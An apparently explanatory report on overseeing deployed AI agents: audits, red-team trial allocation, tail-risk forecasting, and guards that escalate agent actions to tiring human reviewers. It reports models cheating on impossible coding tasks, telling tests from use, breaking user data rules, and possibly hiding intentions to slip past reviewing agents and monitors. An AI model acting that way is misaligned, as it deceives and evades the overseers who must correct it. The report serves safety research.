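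An audit doesn't change a finished model unless the firm trains it again, so the model can respond only to what it has already learned and to what its instructions and surroundings reveal about oversight. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a language model acting as a trader complied more when punishment was strict, and a few random spot checks kept outcomes about as safe as full audits. An exploratory analysis in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that a cue about oversight reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97 to 75 percent of episodes but had no clear effect on models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

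*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated on 22 of 60. This fell to 8 when a sentence added to its instructions announced an AI reviewer, to 6 when the sentence announced a human reviewer, and to 6 when it said that the session was recorded. A sentence that told the model not to cheat in this way, and didn't mention an observer, reduced it to 1. In a further test, the model didn't move its cheating to a tool described as unrecorded, although the test was too small to rule out a partial shift.

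If the model had been weighing the chance of getting caught, the warnings about observers should have worked best. The results come from one model and one kind of task, but based on them the firm has little reason to expect that announcing a 40 percent audit rate will deter its agents as it would deter a contractor. The firm can add a plain instruction with almost no effort. It should judge audits of deployed agents by the failures that reviews find or stop, and count deterrence only where its own tests show that the agents respond to audit rates.

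## Dividing red-team effort among scenarios

An audit examines what the firm's agents have already done. In red-teaming, testers try to make the agents fail so that the firm can fix problems before a customer encounters them or a thief exploits them. The testers set up a scenario, such as a customer asking for a discount that the agents aren't allowed to give, run the agents in it and judge the result. Each run is a trial, and judging it takes one review. Agents can respond differently to the same scenario, so testers may run it many times.

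Writers on red-teaming disagree about its purpose. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the main objective is coverage, meaning a full view of the ways a system can do harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) rejects the idea that testers should try to break the system in as many clever ways as they can. Many red teams now use software to generate and run tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between red-teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks.

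A red team could have at least four aims:

- estimate the average failure rate across scenarios
- find as many serious failures as possible
- find at least one failure of each kind
- estimate the highest risk on any input

These sound similar, but they can send the same trials to quite different places.

### Where 100 trials go

Suppose the firm tests three scenarios, and each can fail in only one way. The figures are invented, and we assume for now that the firm knows them.

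| Scenario | Failure probability | Impact of a failure | Expected impact per trial | Trials for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order summaries | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Discounts | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 59 |
| Supplier payments | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 | 1,497 |

The last column uses the same calculation as for a clean audit. Expected impact per trial differs between scenarios by a factor of at most 1.5, but testers need 166 times as many trials for payments as for summaries to be confident of seeing a failure.

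If the firm wants to estimate the average failure rate, and the three scenarios are equally common in use, Neyman allocation gives 64 trials to summaries, 30 to discounts and 6 to payments. The standard deviation of the estimated average is then 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for an even split. The six payment trials will almost certainly produce no failures.

If the firm adds up the impact of every failure that testers find, it should use all 100 trials on summaries. That produces 30 points on average, compared with 20 for either of the other scenarios, but the testers will find the same minor failure about 30 times.

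If the goal is to find one failure of each kind, repeat failures add nothing. After n trials in a scenario with failure probability p, the chance that the next trial finds the first failure there is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Always giving the next trial to the scenario where this chance is highest leads to a split of 15, 64 and 21, which finds two of the three kinds on average. The chance of finding all three is only 4 percent, because payments get only 21 trials. For a firm that cares only about finding all three, the best split of the 100 trials is 9, 29 and 62, which raises that chance to 9 percent.

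The firm could also count each kind once and weight it by impact. Payments then get 94 of the 100 trials, but the testers still have only a 17 percent chance of seeing a payment fail.

That weighting is wrong if the firm's real goal is to reduce expected harm. When one discovery is enough for the firm to repair a scenario, the repair saves the scenario's failure probability times its impact on every future use. This is 0.3 for summaries and 0.2 for each of the others, so a payment repair is worth no more than a discount repair and is much harder to get. The best split is 16, 64 and 20, almost the same as for finding the most kinds. It removes 71 percent of the expected harm on average, and the payment-heavy split removes 32 percent. (As with any harm weights, errors in the impact scores carry over to the split.)

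| Aim | Summaries | Discounts | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average failure rate | 64 | 30 | 6 |
| Most total impact, counting repeats | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Most kinds of failure | 15 | 64 | 21 |
| Best chance of finding all three kinds | 9 | 29 | 62 |
| Most impact, counting each kind once | 2 | 4 | 94 |
| Most expected harm removed by repairs | 16 | 64 | 20 |
| Estimate the highest risk on any input | 33 | 33 | 34 |

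The last row is only a starting point. A scenario covers many possible inputs, such as different wordings of a payment request, and its failure probability is an average over them. An average of 0.002 could mean that every wording fails once in 500 runs, or that one wording in 500 fails every time. The highest failure probability for any single wording is 0.2 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Both cases have the same average, so the averages give no reason to favor any scenario, and the testers should begin by trying as many different inputs as they can.

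### Thompson sampling

In practice, the firm doesn't know the failure probabilities and has to learn them while it tests. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, studied this problem with a method called Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. For each scenario, the method keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that represents how plausible each failure probability is. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and the average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Testing then works like this:

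1. Start every scenario at Beta(1, 1).
2. Draw one random failure probability from each scenario's curve.
3. Multiply each draw by the scenario's impact score, and run the scenario with the highest result.
4. If the agent failed, add 1 to that scenario's a. If it succeeded, add 1 to its b. Return to step 2.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury assign an impact score of 5 to scenarios where an agent should take an irreversible action, 4 to changes that involve payment or need confirmation, 3 to other changes and 1 to looking something up. Suppose a lookup scenario has failed in three of four trials, so its curve is Beta(4, 2), with an average of 0.67. Its score cannot exceed 1. An untested irreversible scenario scores above 1 whenever its draw is above 0.2, so it gets the next trial at least 80 percent of the time. After ten trials without a failure, the irreversible scenario's curve is Beta(1, 11) and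 its average score is 0.42, below the lookup scenario's 0.67, so the lookup scenario usually goes next. Because the draws are random, the method occasionally returns to scenarios that look safe, but less often as the evidence accumulates.

The main version also uses what testers know before the first trial. It fits a statistical model to all results so far, using features such as whether a scenario involves a payment, and predicts a failure probability for every scenario. Each prediction counts as two imaginary trials, so a scenario with a predicted probability of 0.8 starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), which has a mean of 0.65.

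### The airline test

They tested this on 70 airline customer-service scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to simulated customers. They had 824 recorded trials, 6 to 17 per scenario. Each allocation method chose one scenario at a time and received a recorded result after each choice. They repeated this 30 times with the results in different orders, and compared each method's total impact with that of an oracle that selects the best results with all of them available in advance.

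| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with features found 86 percent of the impact that the oracle found, and uniform allocation found 25 percent. Thompson sampling with features found 3.5 times as much impact as uniform allocation with 50 trials, 2.4 times as much with 300 and 1.2 times as much with 700. The gap narrows because every method draws from the same 824 results and has to use up what is left near the end.

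A simple rule, shown in the third row of the table, gets most of this advantage without Thompson sampling. It treats untested scenarios as certain to fail, then runs the scenario with the highest failure rate times impact nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. It was 4 points behind Thompson sampling with 50 trials and slightly ahead with 100, though the lead at 100 could be chance. Thompson sampling was clearly better at 300 and 500 trials, where the simple rule was still making a tenth of its choices at random. Scenario features helped only in the first 100 or so trials. A firm with a small testing budget could start with the simple rule and lose little.

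The savings came mostly from avoiding 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed. Uniform allocation used 34 percent of its first 50 trials on them, while Thompson sampling with features used 2.8 percent. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than verified as safe. Each scenario had about 12 recorded trials, and an agent that fails 5 percent of the time would have a 54 percent chance of showing no failures in that many.

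The test also provides little evidence about rare failures. Judging by the reported failures per dollar, the agent failed in about 42 percent of uniformly allocated trials, so a few trials were often enough to identify a bad scenario. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably fail less often and in different scenarios. Replay is a reasonable way to compare allocation methods cheaply, but a firm shouldn't expect the same gains on agents that rarely fail.

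When failures are rare, the result can depend heavily on the flat starting curve. In the three-scenario example, payments have an impact of 100. After 98 clean payment trials, the average draw is still 0.01, so the average score is 1. Order summaries could match that only by failing every time. Thompson sampling would therefore put most of the 100 trials into payments, although summaries have the highest expected impact per trial. The firm may welcome that caution, but it comes from assuming before testing that a 90 percent failure rate was as plausible as a 0.1 percent rate. The problem is much smaller when impact scores range only from 1 to 5.

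### When repeats earn nothing

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's objective adds the full impact of every failure, even the tenth in the same scenario. The oracle scored 250 with 50 trials, so it found 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. Its score would be the same whether those failures came from five scenarios or fifty. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

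The recorded data limited this repetition to at most 17 trials per scenario. A live test has no such limit, so the method could find one irreversible scenario that fails nearly every time and run it until the budget was gone. Engineers may need several examples to find the cause of a failure, and further trials to check a repair. But the value of each repeat falls quickly, and for expected harm it falls to zero once the firm has what it needs to make the repair. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that spreading trials over more scenarios, with fewer in each, can also give the most precise estimate of average performance.

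Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, studied a version of the problem that arose from checking the security of power systems. The searcher has several sources of test cases, and each request to a source returns a random case, which may or may not be interesting. The aim is to find as many different interesting cases as possible, so repeated finds do not count.

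Their rule, Good-UCB, uses the Good–Turing estimate of how likely the next request to each source is to reveal something new. Here, that estimate is the share of requests to the source that returned an interesting case seen only once. The rule adds a margin for error to each estimate and chooses the source with the highest total. In a 2012 version of the paper, they show that Good-UCB makes fewer discoveries than an oracle strategy, by a gap that grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of requests.

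Suppose testers run 40 trials with each of two scenario generators. The first produces the same failure 12 times, and the second produces two different failures, once each. A rule that counts failures would choose the first generator. The Good–Turing estimate is zero for the first and 2/40, or 5 percent, for the second. Both have had 40 trials, so their margins are similar and Good-UCB chooses the second. Good-UCB requires someone to decide when two failures are the same, which is easy for "the agent paid the wrong supplier" and harder for "the agent misled the customer."

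### A minimum for every kind

A simpler safeguard is to give every kind of scenario a few trials before dividing the rest. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested this on benchmark tasks grouped by which models failed them. The aim was to find which of 25 groups a given model was worst at. The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the estimated order of the groups matches the true order and about 0 when it is no better than guessing.

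One allocation guaranteed each group three tasks and divided the rest in proportion to group size, while the other split all tasks equally. With 25 tasks, the first scored 0.95 and the equal split scored 0.00. With 50 tasks, both scored 0.88. From 100 tasks on, the equal split scored slightly higher because proportional shares gave small groups fewer tasks.

The gap at 25 tasks is less impressive than it looks. A budget of 25 tasks can give the three-task minimum to at most eight of the 25 groups. The equal split gave each group about one task, which is noisy but should still give some information, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the scoring ignored groups with fewer than three tasks. The groups also came partly from the tested models' own results, and a firm wouldn't have such results for a new model.

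In Saban's more realistic test, which built the groups without the model under test, the minimum-first allocation scored 0.33 with 25 tasks, hardly better than 0.31 for random selection. With 50 tasks it scored 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random selection and 0.64 for a sample balanced across benchmarks. With 100 tasks, the balanced sample was about as good. Minimum coverage therefore seems to help most when the budget is large enough to reach many groups but too small for other methods to reach them by chance.

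A method that works well for one aim can fail completely at another. With 25 tasks, an adaptive method that picks the most informative questions was the best of six at ranking models by overall accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but scored 0.00 at identifying a model's weak groups. The minimum-first method was the best at identifying weak groups and the worst at ranking models.

Three trials per kind are enough to compare common weaknesses, but they rarely expose uncommon ones. They have a 95 percent chance of revealing a failure only if the scenario fails in at least 63 percent of trials. For the discount scenario, the chance is 14 percent. The firm should set its minimum number of trials according to the failure rate it wants to detect, and use a higher minimum for high-impact scenarios.

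### Forecasting the worst input

A red team may run a few thousand queries, while customers will send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest risk among the millions from the highest risks in the sample. They measure a query's risk as the probability that it produces a specified harmful behavior. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show this probability, since a query that fails one time in 10,000 will nearly always pass.

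Suppose testers measure this probability for 1,000 random queries. One query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. As the queries became ten times rarer, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7 percent.

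Jones and colleagues generally convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, justifies this method. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes the one that makes the plot a straight line.

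The forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

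The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. A firm could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but a single forecast is weak evidence that the agents are safe.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because it can be calculated from a model's output probabilities with little compute. The probability of any harmful answer is more relevant but takes many samples to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also shows why a single trial per input can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 plainly harmful requests when it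 answered each once with its most likely words, but to 74 percent at least once when it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness.

Ordinary rewording also changed the risk, sometimes by several powers of ten, so even a thorough test of one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70 percent. This was much easier than the forecast Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the sample.

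### Rare kinds of input

The straight line can fail when the sample contains none of the riskiest kind of input. Suppose the agents handle one type of customer request very badly, and one request in 10,000 is of that type. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of missing the type, while a deployment with 100,000 requests will contain about ten. If the sample misses it, the line describes only the ordinary requests, even if it fits them well.

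Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This result is less reassuring than Jones and colleagues' 34 percent. Jones and colleagues had a single model generate the queries for each substance, which may have made their samples more uniform than real traffic.

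Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if risks on common inputs carry little information about risks on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. They propose retraining the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. A firm that can't retrain its model could instead sample every kind of input it knows about and make a separate forecast for each. This is another reason to set a minimum for every kind, though a minimum can't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

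All of these forecasts assume that agents behave the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish testing from use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Running more trials won't correct for that under either the average-case or the worst-case criterion.

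### Choosing who writes the tests

Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to allocate effort. A red team with a fixed budget could have a cheap model write many test queries or an expensive model write fewer, and it wants the riskiest query it can get. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much. After a trial run of 100 to 1,000 queries from each, they used the forecast to predict which model would produce the riskier query if it got the whole budget.

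Across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast identified the better model 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the model that was better in most combinations would have been right 54 percent of the time. When the two models' best queries differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time.

A gain of 9 points is modest, and the trial run uses part of the budget. The forecast helps most when the difference between the models is large, which is also when a wrong choice does the most damage. If the two forecasts are close, the firm can divide the remaining budget between the models. This also protects the firm if one model never writes a certain kind of test.

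## Deciding which agent actions go to a person

Once the agents are in use, their actions arrive one at a time. A guard, the program that screens them, has to allow each action or escalate it, which pauses the agent until a person decides. It can't rank the whole day's actions and send the top 1,000 to reviewers, because it must rule on a payment at ten in the morning before it knows what the afternoon will bring. The firm needs a rule that works on a single action and keeps the number of escalations within what reviewers can handle:

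1. Score each action by its probability of being dangerous and the damage it could do.
2. Set a threshold on the score.
3. Allow actions below the threshold and escalate the rest.
4. Measure how many actions reach reviewers, how long they wait and what reviewers decide. Audit a random sample of the allowed actions to find what the guard missed.
5. Adjust the threshold and repeat.

The score has to account for what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, and the user had said that only totals could leave the firm. Their monitor, which traces where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2 percent of 120 requests that broke a user's rules.

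Most actions may not need a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI screens the actions of Codex, its coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

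At that rate, the firm's 100,000 daily actions would produce only 30 questions for a person. But a short queue doesn't show that few dangerous actions got through. On invented cases of overeager behavior, such as irreversible deletions, the reviewing agent denied 90.3 percent and let the rest pass. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks benign, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't check actions.

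### From a threshold to a price

Suppose the guard's scores sort the day's 100,000 actions into five bands, and 100 of the actions are dangerous. Allowing a dangerous action counts as a loss of 50, and interrupting an agent over a safe one counts as a loss of 1. If reviewers always decide correctly, escalating an action that has probability p of being dangerous reduces the loss by 50p − (1 − p) on average.

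| Band | Actions | Dangerous | Danger probability | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 40 | 40% | 19.4 |
| High | 900 | 36 | 4% | 1.04 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 16 | 0.4% | −0.80 |
| Low | 15,000 | 6 | 0.04% | −0.98 |
| Lowest | 80,000 | 2 | 0.0025% | −1.00 |

The threshold is again 1/51, or about 2 percent, so the guard should escalate the top two bands. Those contain 1,000 actions, which happens to equal the firm's oversight budget. The guard lets 24 dangerous actions through and interrupts 924 safe ones, for a total loss of 2,124, the lowest of any cutoff between bands.

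If traffic doubles, the same threshold sends 2,000 actions to people who can read 1,000. The firm can instead set a minimum saving and escalate an action only if review would save at least that much harm. With doubled traffic, reviewers have time for all 200 actions in the highest band and 800 of the 1,800 in the next. The minimum is then 1.04 units of harm, the saving from the least valuable review they have time for. The firm can also use this figure to estimate the value of more staff. At one review a minute, another hour of reviewing would save about 62 units of harm.

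When reviews take different amounts of time, the guard should compare what each review saves per minute with a threshold. A one-minute payment check that saves 3 is worth more per minute than a ten-minute code review that saves 10, or 1 per minute. If the threshold is 2 per minute, the guard should escalate the payment and allow the code change.

Mathematicians call this price a Lagrange multiplier. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a system that divides classification tasks between an AI model and a simulated expert. One penalty rises when the system sends the expert more cases than the budget allows, and another rises when it sends too few. The firm could similarly compare reviews used with reviews planned every hour, and raise the multiplier when staff have used more than planned. If the multiplier were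 fixed and too low, the morning's requests would use up the budget and nobody would check the afternoon's.

Balancing reviewers' workload over a month is not the same as balancing it every day, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Their method takes a batch of cases, such as one day's, and assigns them all at once within each reviewer's limit, which avoids sending everything to the most accurate reviewer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything should decide only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err. In tests on bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, Alves and colleagues' method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent.

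### Capping the share of danger that gets through

Managers may not want to say how many needless interruptions equal one missed danger. They can instead cap the missed-danger rate, the share of dangerous actions that the guard allows, and choose the rule with the fewest false alarms that stays within the cap. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the best rule of this kind in 1933. The guard ranks scores by how common they are among dangerous actions relative to safe ones, and escalates from the top of the ranking down until the missed-danger rate falls to the cap.

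The guard escalates actions from the highest of the five bands first. If a cap falls inside a band, the guard escalates a random subset of that band's actions.

| Cap on missed danger | Actions escalated | Safe actions interrupted | Implied harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 24 to 249 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 4.4% | 249 |
| 5% | 12,500 | 12.4% | 2,499 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 60% | 39,999 |
| 0% | 100,000 | 100% | Above 39,999 |

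The last column shows how many times worse a missed danger would have to be than a needless interruption for the expected-cost rule to escalate the same actions as the cap. A manager who sets a 1 percent cap is acting as though one missed danger were as bad as 40,000 interruptions. That may be right for actions that could bankrupt the firm, but it would be strange for ordinary refunds. The cap also counts all dangerous actions equally, so a firm whose agents take both kinds of action should set a separate cap for each.

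Alves and colleagues make the same conversion for a cap on false alarms. The usual goal with their fraud data is to catch as much fraud as possible while rejecting at most 5 percent of honest applicants. They calculate that this corresponds to weighting a missed fraud about 17.5 times as heavily as a false alarm. A firm with a fixed number of reviewers may find this version more practical, because when danger is rare, nearly all escalations are false alarms, and capping them is almost the same as limiting reviews.

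With a cap of zero, the extreme case, the lowest-scoring dangerous action alone sets the threshold. If the guard gives even one dangerous action the same score as a perfectly routine one, it has to escalate every routine action.

Turan faced this problem with the 125 agent actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set included 23 disguised or adversarial actions and 12 that looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder that software can easily rebuild. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the others. The penalties were 50 for allowing an action that should be blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for either a false alarm or escalating an action that should be blocked.

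The guard had to escalate about 100 percent of the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous ones (those labeled "needs approval" or "block"). Minimizing expected loss also led it to escalate almost everything. A stronger scoring model could safely allow only a small share of actions. But two thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, so escalating was usually the right decision. The result shows how a guard can fail on hard cases, but it doesn't predict how one would perform on ordinary traffic.

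The cap also requires people to agree on what counts as dangerous. Turan's three simulated reviewers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 38 actions unsafe, and the "cautious" one considered 80 unsafe. A guard that escalated only the pragmatic reviewer's 38 would have a missed-danger rate of zero by that reviewer's standard and at least 52 percent by the cautious reviewer's.

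### A simulated reviewer who tires

So far the reviewers have been equally good all day. Turan assumes instead that a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each one. After 65 requests, the reviewer catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions. Turan replayed the 125 scored actions with different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard allowed them or the tired reviewer did.

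| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at best rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions (57 percent), while escalating 64 percent of actions lets through about 35.

No people took part in this test. Turan assumed the fatigue formula and simulated its effects, as the paper states. Zhang and colleagues also simulate their experts, and they assume a curve whose shape comes from psychology research. The expert first warms up, then declines along an S-shaped path, and recovers overnight. Both papers show what follows if reviewers tire in these ways, but not whether people reviewing agent actions do.

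In Turan's formula, extra escalations do harm only when the reviewer reads them before dangerous actions, because they leave less attention for those actions. If the reviewer could read the riskiest requests first, adding low-risk requests at the end wouldn't reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. But even with all 83 dangerous actions in front, the reviewer would miss more than a third of them at a capacity of 25. So most of the 42 percent comes from giving one reviewer far too many dangerous actions, and a better threshold could recover only a little of it.

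### What reviewers catch in practice

Review can become less reliable when people receive many requests. The most direct measurement for coding agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

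The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the testers' initial performance is a bigger problem for Turan's model, which assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Fresh testers missed five commands in six. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the firm's staff would. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automated classifier called auto mode, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

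Adding these testers as a second check would hardly have helped. They blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

A firm should account for its reviewers' measured accuracy when it sets the escalation threshold. If they catch 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, reviewing an action with danger probability p prevents an expected loss of only 6.8p, not 50p. Escalation is then worthwhile above about 13 percent instead of 2 percent, so only actions in the highest band would go to a person. Human review alone could not meet a 10 percent cap on missed danger, because 86 percent of dangerous actions would get through even if the guard escalated everything. To meet the cap, the firm would have to block some actions automatically or improve its reviews.

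Records from real projects show a slower change. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure its quality.

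Some users barely review at all. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 study participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt had not given enough information to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from habit or a wish to keep working. A guard trained on those approvals would learn the users' habits along with their judgment.

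Better approval prompts can help people catch unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people make 960 decisions on agent requests, half of them unsafe. With a plain prompt, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. With a display that stated the combined effect of the request and the agent's earlier steps, they approved 24.2 percent and took 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain log with the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5 percent. The difference between the log and the display could be chance.

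The slower display is worth the time if reviewers see the riskiest actions first. Suppose staff have about four and a half hours, enough to review 1,000 requests with plain prompts. With the slower display, they can review about 490 of them. If they start with the highest-risk band, they would stop about 42 dangerous actions, compared with 34 using plain prompts. If the same requests came in random order, they would stop about 28 with the slower display, and still 34 with plain prompts.

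Speed and confidence are poor substitutes for this kind of test. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of displaying an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

### Batching, delay and reversibility

Letting a person approve several actions together reduces the number of prompts. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. This works only if the type is narrow. Anthropic found that nearly half of its active command-line users had written standing rules to allow certain commands. Many of those rules covered any script in a given programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* restricts each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary instead of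 a whole tool.

People can also approve a plan before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as one way to reduce interruptions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People evidently read plans more critically, though they may reject many for reasons other than safety. The agent may also not follow an approved plan, so the guard still has to check the steps that could do serious damage.

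Escalating an action delays it, and the delay grows sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and variable review times, the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − a) hours, where μ is how many requests the reviewer can finish per hour and a is how many arrive. If the reviewer can finish 30 an hour, the average request takes four minutes when 15 arrive per hour, 20 minutes when 27 arrive and an hour when 29 arrive. The firm should therefore plan to use less than its full oversight budget for live decisions, and give reviewers audits to do when the queue is empty.

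A surge of flags can overwhelm reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 internal transcripts that its monitors flag each week. At that pace, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take about two years to review, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the repair. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

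Those delays matter less if the firm can undo the action. If a backup cuts the loss on a wrongly allowed action from 50 to 2, the threshold rises from 2 to 33 percent, so the guard can allow many more actions. Anthropic uses a similar distinction to grade harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show users whether they could recover from an action.

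The firm can also make more actions reversible. If it holds outgoing payments for an hour, reviewers can read the riskiest first while the agents continue with other work. The firm has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. A change that staff can easily undo can reasonably proceed, but an irreversible payment should stay blocked.

### Seeded test cases

A firm can test its reviewers by inserting actions it knows to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with its testers. Pistillo and colleagues point to US precedents. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the regulator knows. Pistillo and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a test of the people who review flags from its internal monitors.

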